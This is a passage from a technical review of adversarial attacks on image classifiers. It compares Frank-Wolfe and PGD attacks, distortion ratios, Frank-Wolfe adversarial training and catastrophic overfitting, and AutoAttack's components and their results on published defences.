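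In a fixed-budget threat model, a success with a perturbation of 0.019 counts the same as one with 0.049. The smaller perturbation matters if the attacker wants to avoid notice. It also shows that the budget of 0.05 was more than twice what the average image required, which helps explain why all the multi-step attacks succeeded.

Distortion can also be small in ℓ2 length, and this does not depend on stopping early. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20 steps of Frank-Wolfe on CIFAR-10 classifiers of three architectures at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They measured the distortion ratio, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by the largest possible length, ε√d. On standard models the ratio was small, even though the perturbations came close to the budget in ℓ∞ norm. Some pixels moved almost the full distance while many others barely moved, as one would expect if their gradient signs kept flipping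 and the corners cancelled out when averaged. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts didn't make the same comparison for PGD, because a large enough step size pushes its ratio to the maximum on any model.

Chen and colleagues also built a black-box version, which estimates each gradient by querying the model at pairs of points on either side of the current image. Unlike in the white-box tests, the success rates differed. On ImageNet, with at most 50,000 queries per image, the better of two Frank-Wolfe variants succeeded on 98.4% of images with an average of 15,099 queries. NES-PGD, which runs PGD on estimated gradients, succeeded on 88.0% with an average of 26,303. On MNIST, Frank-Wolfe averaged about 1,100 queries and NES-PGD about 5,300. These results are better evidence of Frank-Wolfe's strength than the white-box results, but they concern a different problem. Estimated gradients are noisy, and Frank-Wolfe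 averaged them with a momentum factor of 0.99 or more, which Chen and colleagues expected to reduce the noise. A white-box attack computes its gradients exactly, so it doesn't have this noise.

### ℓ1 attacks at very small budgets

Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked three models: a logistic regression on MNIST, and a ResNet-56 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. None was adversarially trained. The attacks were untargeted and used the cross-entropy loss on all 10,000 test images. The table shows the ResNet-56's accuracy under each attack at the largest budget, 64/255. Its clean accuracy was 94.37%.

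| Attack | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Values changed after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.26% | 94.20% | 94.19% | 2,957 of 3,072 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 92.88% | 92.25% | 92.08% | 2.8 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 92.88% | 92.23% | 92.13% | 2.0 |
| Away-step Frank-Wolfe | 93.23% | 92.27% | 92.10% | 2.8 |

After ten steps, basic Frank-Wolfe had reduced the number of correctly classified images by 229, and PGD had reduced it by 18. The three Frank-Wolfe variants finished within five images of each other, so momentum helped no more than away steps did. The away-step method was behind after one step, apparently because its first step used only half the budget. At each of the three larger budgets, the classifier's accuracy after one step of this method was within 0.01 points of its accuracy after one step of basic Frank-Wolfe at half the budget.

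The drop is small because the ℓ1 budget is only about 0.25. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the customary value for CIFAR-10 as 12, which is 48 times as large. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, reports that changing an undefended CIFAR-10 model's prediction took an average ℓ1 perturbation of 2.87. At 0.25, an attack can change the prediction only on the few images that lie very close to a decision boundary. The results rank the attacks on those images but don't show what would happen on the other 92%.

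The linear minimisation oracle in this study ignores the pixel range and puts the whole ℓ1 budget into one colour value. That is usually possible with a budget of 0.25, but no value can move by more than 1, so using up a budget of 12 takes at least twelve values. A Frank-Wolfe attack for ordinary ℓ1 budgets therefore needs an oracle that respects the range. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) describes one that moves the values with the largest gradients to the ends of their range until the budget runs out.

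### The PGD baseline

PGD barely changed the accuracy of any of the three models at any budget. With a budget of 0.01, the logistic regression classified one more image correctly under attack than on clean data (92.69% versus 92.68%). A small budget can't be the only reason PGD had so little effect, because Frank-Wolfe found several times as many adversarial examples within the same limits.

The likely cause is that PGD spread a total change of 0.25 over almost the whole image, which is an inefficient use of an ℓ1 budget. In the earlier four-pixel example, with gradient (0.3, 0.2, −0.4, 0.1), spreading the budget evenly raises the linear approximation of the loss by 0.25ε, the average absolute entry times the budget. Putting it all on the third pixel raises it by 0.4ε. In an image with 3,072 values, the largest absolute gradient entry can be many times the average.

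Korotkova and Katrutsa don't state the step size or direction that PGD used, and Croce and Hein point out that PGD has no established standard form under ℓ1. One possible form takes the steepest ascent step for the ℓ1 norm, which changes only the value with the largest gradient entry. If it starts from the original image with step size ε, its first step is exactly the Frank-Wolfe step, so it would have left 92.88% after one step, as Frank-Wolfe did. The gap after one step, 1.38 points out of an eventual 2.11, therefore comes from the PGD settings and not from any difference between projection and Frank-Wolfe.

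The logistic regression also suits Frank-Wolfe because its loss is a convex function of the image, and a convex function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner. The corners of an ℓ1 budget are the perturbations that put the whole budget on one pixel, and the first Frank-Wolfe step lands on one of them. This explains why further steps barely lowered accuracy, which at a budget of 0.5 was 87.22% after one step and 87.21% after three. After three steps of PGD, it was 92.63%. A deep network's loss is not convex in this way, so the result is a poor guide to how the attacks perform on deep networks.

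Other work on undefended models has found the opposite order. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, introduced SLIDE, a projected ℓ1 attack that updates many values at once. With a suitable number of values per step, it reached a much higher loss on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than the range-respecting Frank-Wolfe attack, in runs of up to 1,000 steps. They suspected that Frank-Wolfe's shrinking step size gave the first few steps too much influence, but didn't test a different step-size rule. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran SLIDE and an ℓ1 version of APGD on two undefended CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 4. These attacks succeeded on 89% to 97% of the images, which shows that an ℓ1 attack can use projection and still be strong.

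Korotkova and Katrutsa's 2025 tables include FGSM as a reference point, run under an ℓ∞ budget rather than the budget used for the other attacks. At 64/255, its perturbation can have an ℓ1 length of 771, about 3,000 times what the other attacks were allowed. FGSM left the ResNet-56 with 20.9% accuracy at that setting, far lower than the other attacks did, but this is not a like-for-like comparison.

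The vision transformer results probably contain a copying error. The row for ten steps of basic Frank-Wolfe gives accuracies of 94.0%, 93.62%, 93.09% and 92.08% at the four budgets, with 2.78 changed values on average. All five numbers match the ResNet-56's exactly. They also don't fit the transformer's other results. Its clean accuracy was 97.28%, five steps of Frank-Wolfe left 97.21% at the largest budget, and ten steps with momentum left 97.22%, so five more basic steps are unlikely to have lowered accuracy to 92.08%.

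This is an inference from the numbers, but it matters because Korotkova and Katrutsa rely on this row when they conclude that basic Frank-Wolfe offers a promising trade-off between sparsity and effectiveness on the transformer. Without that row, the largest advantage over PGD on the transformer is seven images in 10,000. Such a small advantage is unsurprising because the transformer received enlarged images with 150,528 values, and changing two or three of them has little effect.

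### What could carry over to robust models

The two studies suggest looking for fewer iterations, sparser perturbations and smaller distortion on adversarially trained models. Only sparsity under ℓ1 follows from the algorithm, because each step adds at most one changed value on any model, though so few changes may not fool a robust classifier. The other two properties depend on early success. An attack that succeeds after five small steps stops before using its full distortion budget, but on a robust model it may need to run all its iterations.

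Neither study shows which attack is stronger. Chen and colleagues' white-box attacks all had a 100% success rate, and Korotkova and Katrutsa compared Frank-Wolfe with a PGD attack that had almost no effect.

The published version of the 2020 study includes a first test on a robust model, a WideResNet adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, where Frank-Wolfe no longer had an advantage over PGD in speed or distortion. In targeted attacks at 8/255, Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 24.3% for Frank-Wolfe and 24.0% for PGD. Frank-Wolfe took 15.8 iterations on average and PGD 15.6, with distortions of 7.48/255 and 7.49/255, respectively.

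## Frank-Wolfe attacks against adversarially trained classifiers

Frank-Wolfe and PGD performed equally well against the robust WideResNet that Chen and colleagues attacked. Stable gradient signs may explain this result. The signs change little during an attack on an adversarially trained model, so under an ℓ∞ budget both methods push most pixels in the same direction and end near the same corner of the allowed set. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts provide most of the evidence for this in *Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2021), which they revised several times between 2020 and 2022. The versions contain different experiments.

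### Distortion on standard and robust models

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measured low distortion ratios on standard CIFAR-10 models but ratios close to 1 on adversarially trained versions of all three architectures. They used the same 20-step Frank-Wolfe attack on both kinds of model and trained the robust ones with ten-step PGD. The distortion ratio is the perturbation's ℓ2 length divided by its maximum, ε√d. The largest pixel change was close to the limit on both kinds of model, so the ratios were higher on the robust ones because more pixels changed by about that much. The study shows the ratios as density plots and doesn't state averages.

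When Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a ResNet-18 on Frank-Wolfe perturbations, the distortion ratio varied a lot at first but settled after one epoch (one pass through the training images).

The ratio is informative because a Frank-Wolfe perturbation is a weighted average of sign vectors. Let s_l be the vector of gradient signs at step l and α_l its weight in the average. Let n_lj be the number of colour values at which s_l and s_j differ. Each matching value adds 1 to the inner product of the two vectors and each differing value subtracts 1, so the inner product is d − 2n_lj. The squared length of the perturbation is therefore

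‖δ‖₂² = ε² · sum over all l and j of α_l α_j (d − 2n_lj)

The weights sum to one. Dividing by ε²d and taking the square root gives

distortion ratio = √(1 − (4/d) · sum over l < j of α_l α_j n_lj)

The ratio equals 1 only if every gradient sign stays the same across all steps, and any sign change lowers it. The formula omits the final clip to valid pixel values, which further shortens the perturbation where an image is nearly black or white.

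A two-step attack has only one pair of sign vectors, with weights 1 − γ and γ. If n values change sign between the steps, the formula becomes

distortion ratio = √(1 − (4n/d) · γ(1 − γ))

The usual step rule sets γ = 2/3 at the second step. In the earlier four-pixel example, one sign in four changed, so the ratio is 0.88. The ratio is 0.95 if 10% of the signs change and 0.86 if 30% change. If the two gradients were unrelated, about half the signs would differ and the ratio would be 0.75.

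High distortion therefore means that the loss is close to linear along the path of the attack, at least as measured by gradient signs. This fits what Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found around a sample CIFAR-10 image. The loss surface was highly non-linear for a standard model. It was much smoother for two adversarially trained models, one trained with PGD and one with Frank-Wolfe, and varied mainly in the direction of the attack.

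High distortion is not evidence of robustness, however. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate 3s from 7s, and the signs of its gradient are the same at every point. A Frank-Wolfe attack on it would have a distortion ratio of exactly 1 before clipping, yet FGSM raised its error rate to 99%.

### Shorter perturbations and extra steps

Frank-Wolfe therefore loses the advantage in distortion that it had on the undefended ImageNet classifier. On a robust model, an attack that runs all its steps ends up with nearly the largest perturbation the budget allows, so an attacker who chose Frank-Wolfe to keep the changes small would gain very little.

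Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also conclude that extra steps are inefficient once distortion is high. If no signs change, every step returns the same corner, and a 20-step attack gives the same result as FGSM. If a few signs change and the distortion ratio is at least √(1 − η), their bound implies that the distance between the one-step and K-step perturbations should be at most √((K − 1)η) times ε√d.

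This bound holds for the step rule 1/(k + 1), which gives every step equal weight, but not for the usual 2/(k + 2). The four-pixel example is a counterexample. The ratio is 0.88, so η is 0.22 and the bound for two steps is 0.47, but the second pixel moves by 4ε/3 between the first and second steps, a distance of 0.67 in the same units.

The problem is worse for long attacks, because the usual rule gives the first of 20 steps a weight of only 0.5%. If every gradient sign flipped after the first step and then stayed the same, the distortion ratio would be 0.99, even though the attack would end almost exactly opposite the FGSM perturbation. A high ratio after 20 steps shows that the signs were stable in the later steps, but it is little evidence that they were stable in the first few. The two-step ratio is a better test of whether FGSM would have been enough, because the first step has a third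 of the weight.

A separate bound, for attacks that stop at a later step, is correct but loose. For a 20-step attack with a distortion ratio of 0.95, it limits the distance between the perturbation after ten steps and the final one to 6.0ε√d, but any two points within the budget are at most 2ε√d apart.

Measured accuracies are better support for the claim that extra steps add little. In the 2020 version of their study, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts attacked a ResNet-18 that they had trained with ten-step PGD. Its accuracy was 47.75% under PGD with 20 steps, 47.35% with 40 and 47.21% with 100. Going from 20 to 100 steps caused only 54 more errors on the 10,000 test images. Because the attacks used PGD, these results are only indirect evidence about Frank-Wolfe. They also don't show that PGD had found the worst perturbations, because changing the loss or step-size rule can cause errors that more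 of the same steps would not.

### Budget left unused by averaging

Averaging may also weaken Frank-Wolfe on robust models. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel is at +ε, but the first few gradients point toward −ε. The table shows where the pixel ends after 20 steps under three Frank-Wolfe step rules. The last column shows sign-PGD started from the original image with a step of 2.5ε/20. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use this formula for the PGD step size in training.

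| Steps with the wrong sign | Frank-Wolfe, 1/(k + 1) | Frank-Wolfe, 2/(k + 2) | Frank-Wolfe, 4/(k + 4) | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 0.90ε | 0.99ε | 1.00ε | ε |
| First 5 | 0.50ε | 0.86ε | 0.98ε | ε |
| First 10 | 0 | 0.48ε | 0.84ε | 0.25ε |

After five wrong steps, PGD has moved the pixel to −0.625ε and needs 13 of the remaining 15 steps to bring it to +ε. Frank-Wolfe with the usual rule only reaches 0.86ε, because the corners from the wrong steps still have 7% of the weight. After ten wrong steps, Frank-Wolfe ends closer to +ε than PGD does. PGD has moved the pixel to −ε, and its steps are too small to bring it all the way back, though it would still have reached +ε with a step of ε/4. Frank-Wolfe's disadvantage therefore depends on the settings of both attacks, and a Frank-Wolfe rule that gives later steps more weight removes most of it.

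The Frank-Wolfe gap measures how much more the loss could increase, to first order, if the attack used the rest of its budget. A pixel that stops at 0.86ε, with a gradient entry g that still points towards +ε, could add another 0.14ε|g| to the linear approximation of the loss. The gap is the sum of these amounts over all pixels. A pixel inside the limits adds nothing to the gap if its gradient there is zero, since it may already be at its best value.

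High distortion limits how large the problem can be. No pixel moves by more than ε, so the average movement is at least ε times the square of the distortion ratio. At a ratio of 0.95, pixels move by at least 0.9ε on average.

Falling slightly short of the perturbation budget could matter more on a robust model than on a standard one, because many images become vulnerable on a robust model only near the limit. On the undefended ImageNet classifier, successful Frank-Wolfe attacks needed an average perturbation of only 0.019 out of a budget of 0.05, so losing a few percent of the budget would hardly have affected their success rate.

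The ResNet-18 above allows a rough estimate of the effect on accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 84.12% on clean images to 47.75% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, or about 4.5 points for each 1/255 of budget. Suppose a tenth of the pixels were perturbed by only 0.86ε, the rest by the full ε, and all gradient entries had the same size. The attack would lose 1.4% of its linear gain, as if its budget were 0.11/255 smaller. Accuracy would then be about half a point higher, which is roughly how much it fell when PGD went from 20 to 100 steps.

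This estimate is based on reasoning about the update rule and still needs to be tested. The effect could be smaller, because the gradient entries that keep changing sign may be the small ones. It could also be larger if the early gradients point the attack in the wrong direction on the images that are hardest to attack successfully.

Several changes could recover the lost budget. The simplest is to evaluate the corner ε · sign(δ) as well as the final average, which takes one extra forward pass. Away steps can drop misleading early corners. Braun and colleagues trace these steps to Wolfe's work in 1970, after it had become clear that zigzagging limits the basic method's convergence rate. Korotkova and Katrutsa suggest choosing the step size adaptively, provided this doesn't take too much extra computation.

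### Frank-Wolfe inside adversarial training

Adversarial training also shows how Frank-Wolfe behaves on robust models, because the attack runs against a model as it becomes robust. In 2020 Tsiligkaridis and Roberts replaced the ten PGD steps in adversarial training with ten Frank-Wolfe steps and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. They then attacked the finished models with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. SVHN, in the last row, is a dataset of photographs of house numbers.

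| Dataset and network | Accuracy after Frank-Wolfe training | Accuracy after PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.22% | 47.21% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 48.77% | 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception v3 | 46.88% | 47.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 48.26% | 48.68% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 56.42% | 52.88% |

Frank-Wolfe and PGD training produced about equally robust CIFAR-10 models. On SVHN, Frank-Wolfe training led by 3.5 points. On a subset of 1,000 SVHN images, 100-step PGD left 55.5% accuracy on the Frank-Wolfe model and 55.0% on the PGD model. The gradient-free Square Attack left only 54.2% and 52.0%, so PGD had overstated the robustness of both models. The 3.5-point lead may be real, but a stronger attack would have to confirm it.

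Equal results in training are only weak evidence that Frank-Wolfe is as strong an attack as PGD. An attack could be noticeably weaker than PGD and still train a model of similar robustness, as long as it is not so weak that the model learns to evade it. In the 2022 version of the study, training with two-step PGD led to 44.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.38% for ten steps.

The study's main practical result is FW-AT-Adapt, a training method that uses distortion to choose the number of attack steps. The method begins each epoch with a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack and measures the attack's distortion ratio. If the ratio is above a threshold, the gradient signs are stable and the method uses few steps for the rest of the epoch; otherwise it uses more. An earlier version began each epoch with a long attack, such as ten steps, and switched to a shorter one once the ratio was high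 enough.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2 steps | 44.12% | 15.3 minutes |
| FW-AT-Adapt | 45.09% | 16.9 minutes |
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.38% | 49.8 minutes |

FW-AT-Adapt comes within 0.3 points of ten-step PGD in about a third of the training time. The saving comes from using fewer steps, not from replacing PGD with Frank-Wolfe. Two-step PGD is slightly faster than FW-AT-Adapt, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report that Frank-Wolfe and PGD training take about the same time when the number of steps is the same. Compared with two-step PGD, the adaptive rule gained about one point and took 1.6 minutes longer to train.

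Averaged over five training runs, the threshold with the best trade-off between time and accuracy was a ratio of about 0.9 for a budget of 8/255 and 0.88 for 16/255. By the two-step formula, these ratios correspond to sign changes in about 21% and 25% of the pixels. With these thresholds, attacks were short at first and moderately longer later.

The ratio of the two-step attack tended to fall during training, particularly with high thresholds, which quickly led to attacks with many steps. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts take this to mean that stronger multi-step attacks become more useful later in training. This qualifies the claim that extra steps add little against robust models. A robust model's gradient signs are much more stable than a standard model's, but enough of them still change to make the second and third steps worth taking.

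### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with only one attack step is fast, but it can fail abruptly. A model may become robust to both single-step and multi-step attacks, then lose its robustness to multi-step attacks within a few epochs while still resisting FGSM. This is called catastrophic overfitting. The model has learned to lower the loss at the corner that FGSM reaches, but adversarial examples remain elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

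A two-step Frank-Wolfe attack computes its second gradient at that corner. In an overfitted model, the loss bends between the original image and the corner, so the signs of the two gradients disagree at many pixels and the distortion ratio drops. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that this drop revealed the overfitting even though the two-step attack fooled the model only 16% of the time, a rate that alone would have suggested a fairly robust model. The low rate is expected because the attack moves each pixel whose sign has flipped only to ε/3 on the other side of its original value.

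Gradient alignment, an older signal of the same failure, measures the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compared it with the distortion ratio on 1,024 CIFAR-10 validation images over seven epochs in which a model overfitted. Both signals distinguished the overfitted model from the earlier one. Gradient alignment seemed to separate them slightly more clearly, while the distortion ratio shifted more gradually during the failure.

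Adding gradient alignment to the training loss can prevent catastrophic overfitting, but it requires a second round of backpropagation, which slows training. The resulting models are still less robust than those from multi-step training. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts conclude that single-step training must have some other weakness.

### Missing comparisons with APGD and AutoAttack

A limited literature search that extended into 2026 found no direct comparison of a Frank-Wolfe attack with APGD or AutoAttack on adversarially trained models under an ℓ∞ budget. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether Frank-Wolfe is as strong as the attacks researchers now use to measure robustness.

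The closest result is the tie between Frank-Wolfe and ordinary PGD that Chen and colleagues reported in 2020. Both attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which breaks far fewer images than an untargeted attack does. On the PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, a randomly targeted PGD attack left 75.30% accuracy, compared with 47.75% for the untargeted version. Two attacks could therefore tie on the images that are vulnerable to a random target and still differ on the many others that only an untargeted attack can break. The nearly equal distortions also don't show whether the attacks left some of their budget unused, because ℓ∞ distortion measures only the largest change to any pixel.

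Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran Frank-Wolfe on many robust models, but they used it to train the models and measure distortion, and tested robustness with PGD, black-box attacks and AutoAttack. The newest Frank-Wolfe attack study that the search found, by Korotkova and Katrutsa, includes no robust models. It lists ℓ∞ among its constraints, but its tables report Frank-Wolfe results only for ℓ1.

Other first-order attacks have had the kind of test that is missing for Frank-Wolfe attacks. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares APGD with two attacks based on the conjugate gradient method, which combines each new gradient with the previous search direction. It tests them on robust models from RobustBench, using 10,000 images at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 5,000 images at 4/255 for ImageNet. It also counts the images on which one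 attack succeeded and the other failed, which shows whether a new attack adds anything to an existing one.

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues evaluated 30 robust models with a pool of seven minimum-norm attack algorithms, none of which was a Frank-Wolfe method. A standard Frank-Wolfe attack works with a fixed budget, so it would have needed changes to fit into the pool. APGD has the same limitation, and Scionis and colleagues adapted it by letting the budget grow or shrink during the run. Frank-Wolfe could be adapted in a similar way.

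Indirect evidence suggests that Frank-Wolfe may be weaker than the strongest attacks. Croce and Hein compared APGD with momentum PGD on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images and several fixed step sizes for PGD. APGD reached a higher loss for every number of iterations and almost always reduced the models' accuracy further. If Frank-Wolfe only matches ordinary PGD on robust models, it is probably weaker than APGD. This is a guess, because a Frank-Wolfe attack with a better step rule might do better than the version Chen and colleagues tested.

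Staying within the perturbation budget at every step may weaken an attack. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) introduces an attack that enlarges the budget during the search and then returns to the original limit. On 105 robust models, it had a higher success rate than AutoAttack and reduced the time for forward and backward passes by factors of 38.3 and 15.9, respectively. The larger budget lets the search cross regions outside the original limit. Ordinary Frank-Wolfe stays within that limit by design, and PGD returns to it with each projection.

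## Choosing the attack to compare against

Plain PGD misses many adversarial examples on adversarially trained models, so beating it on such a model is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained one model for each row of the table with ten-step PGD, and tested each with 50-step PGD and with AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap |
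|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.11% | 45.38% | 4.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 31.29% | 22.62% | 8.67 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 27.37% | 23.10% | 4.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 16.46% | 11.30% | 5.16 |

On the first model, a new attack could break 400 more images than PGD out of 10,000 and still be weaker than AutoAttack. On the second model, AutoAttack broke more than a quarter of the images that survived PGD.

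More PGD steps would close little of this gap. AutoAttack also differs from plain PGD in its step sizes, restarts, loss and choice of target classes. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts don't separate these causes, but Croce and Hein report enough results on other models to separate them.

### Step size and restarts

Croce and Hein ran PGD with cross-entropy, 100 iterations and five restarts at three fixed step sizes. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under attack was 44.93% with a step of ε/10, 44.83% with ε/4 and 46.46% with 2ε. The two smaller steps were almost equally effective, while 2ε left accuracy 1.6 points higher than ε/4. The best step size varied between models, so using the same one for every model will sometimes give a weaker attack.

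APGD, the first component of AutoAttack, chooses the step size itself. It starts at 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

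If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raise the loss, APGD halves the step size to ε and restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. The large early steps explore the allowed set, and the smaller later ones refine the best candidate. The user sets only the number of iterations.

APGD also uses momentum. With η for the step size and P for the projection, each update after the first is

v = P(δ + η · sign(g))

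δ_new = P(δ + 0.75(v − δ) + 0.25(δ − δ_previous))

With the same number of iterations and restarts as PGD, APGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 44.56%, 0.27 points lower than PGD did with a step size of ε/4. A single APGD run reduced it to 44.75%, so the extra restarts lowered accuracy by another 0.19 points. Step size and restarts can matter more on other models, but their effects here are far too small to explain a gap of several points.

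### Vanishing gradients and the DLR loss

Cross-entropy can fail completely as an attack loss. If p_i is the probability that the classifier gives to class i, and ∇z_i is the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the image, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + sum over i ≠ y of p_i · ∇z_i

When the classifier is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction.

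In the earlier three-class example, the logits 4, 2 and 1 give the true class a probability of 84%. If the logits are 100 times larger, the second class has a probability of about e^−200, or 10^−87, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't move. A Frank-Wolfe attack that used the same sign function would move back towards the original image.

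Croce and Hein showed the problem on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and PGD had little effect until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. Without rescaling, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss avoids probabilities. It subtracts the true class's logit from the highest wrong one, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. But its gradient still grows and shrinks with the logits, and an extreme rescaling could cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes the scale by dividing by another difference of logits:

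DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits 4, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = −0.67. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/300, which is the same value, and adding a constant to all of them also leaves the loss unchanged. If the attack moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the loss becomes −(2.5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.25, which is positive because the input is now misclassified.

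Across 43 models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks, APGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with DLR. A few models account for most of the difference. On one model from Pang and colleagues, APGD left an accuracy of 85.58% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. The choice of loss matters much less for ordinary adversarially trained models, and DLR is not always better.

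### Aiming at several wrong classes

An untargeted attack tends to push the image towards whichever wrong class is closest at the time. That class may be unreachable within the budget even though another is reachable. Targeted APGD makes a separate run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes per image, so the attack tries them all. The image counts as broken if any run succeeds. The randomly targeted PGD attack described earlier tried only one class per image.

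The targeted version of DLR, with t for the target class, is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The new denominator prevents the loss from becoming constant. Suppose the logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the target class has logit 1. With the original denominator, the loss would be −(4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = −1, and would stay there if the target's logit rose to 1.5. With the new denominator, the loss rises from −0.86 to −0.77, so the attack has a gradient to follow.

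The table shows how much each change contributes on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, from Carmon et al., Rice et al., Engstrom et al. and Mądry et al. The untargeted attacks all used 100 iterations and five restarts. PGD used a step size of ε/4.

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, untargeted DLR | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
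| Carmon | 61.86% | 61.47% | 60.64% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Rice | 56.82% | 56.76% | 55.72% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| Engstrom | 51.90% | 51.52% | 52.65% | 49.32% | 49.25% |
| Mądry | 44.83% | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

Replacing PGD with APGD gained 0.06 to 0.39 points. Untargeted DLR was better than cross-entropy on two models and worse on the other two. Targeting gained a further 0.28 to 2.29 points over the better untargeted loss. This was the largest contribution on every model, though only by a small margin on Mądry's. Some of the gain from targeting comes from extra computation, since the targeted attack makes nine runs instead of five.

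The total gap between PGD and AutoAttack is at most 3.4 points in this table, less than the 4.73 points Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measured. Their PGD may have been weaker for other reasons, such as fewer restarts.

### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, another component of AutoAttack, is a minimum-norm attack. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, and succeeds if the one it finds fits within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. AutoAttack uses the targeted version of FAB, which it runs against nine classes. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's logit at each iteration, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so it can work where the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

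Square Attack, the gradient-free component, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It was the strongest component or tied for strongest on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested.

Square Attack also helps when abrupt jumps in a model's output make gradients unreliable. A CIFAR-10 defence of this kind, from Xiao and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. FAB broke no images, targeted APGD left 32.34% accuracy and Square Attack left 20.44%. The full ensemble left 18.50%, which still overestimated the defence's robustness, because Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images when given twice as many queries and ten restarts.

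AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four components succeeds, which protects against a single component failing. Targeted APGD was at most 12 points behind the best component on every model, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

### What AutoAttack found in published defences

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack, with the same settings throughout, to 49 deterministic models from published defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The largest drop was for an MNIST model, from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

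AutoAttack also lowered the reported accuracy of all nine randomised models in the study, seven of them by more than 10 points. For these models, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 passes through the network before each APGD step, because a single pass gives a noisy direction.

The four adversarially trained models in the table above lost three to five points relative to their original evaluations. That is much less than the broken defences lost, but far more than the differences between most competing attacks on these models.

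*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites AutoAttack's results but tests its own models only with the older FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Its best MNIST model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20. Square Attack is often stronger than PGD on MNIST, so the model's true robust accuracy could be considerably lower.

### Attempts to improve on AutoAttack

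Later attacks have mostly reduced the cost of an evaluation, with only small gains in strength on adversarially trained models.

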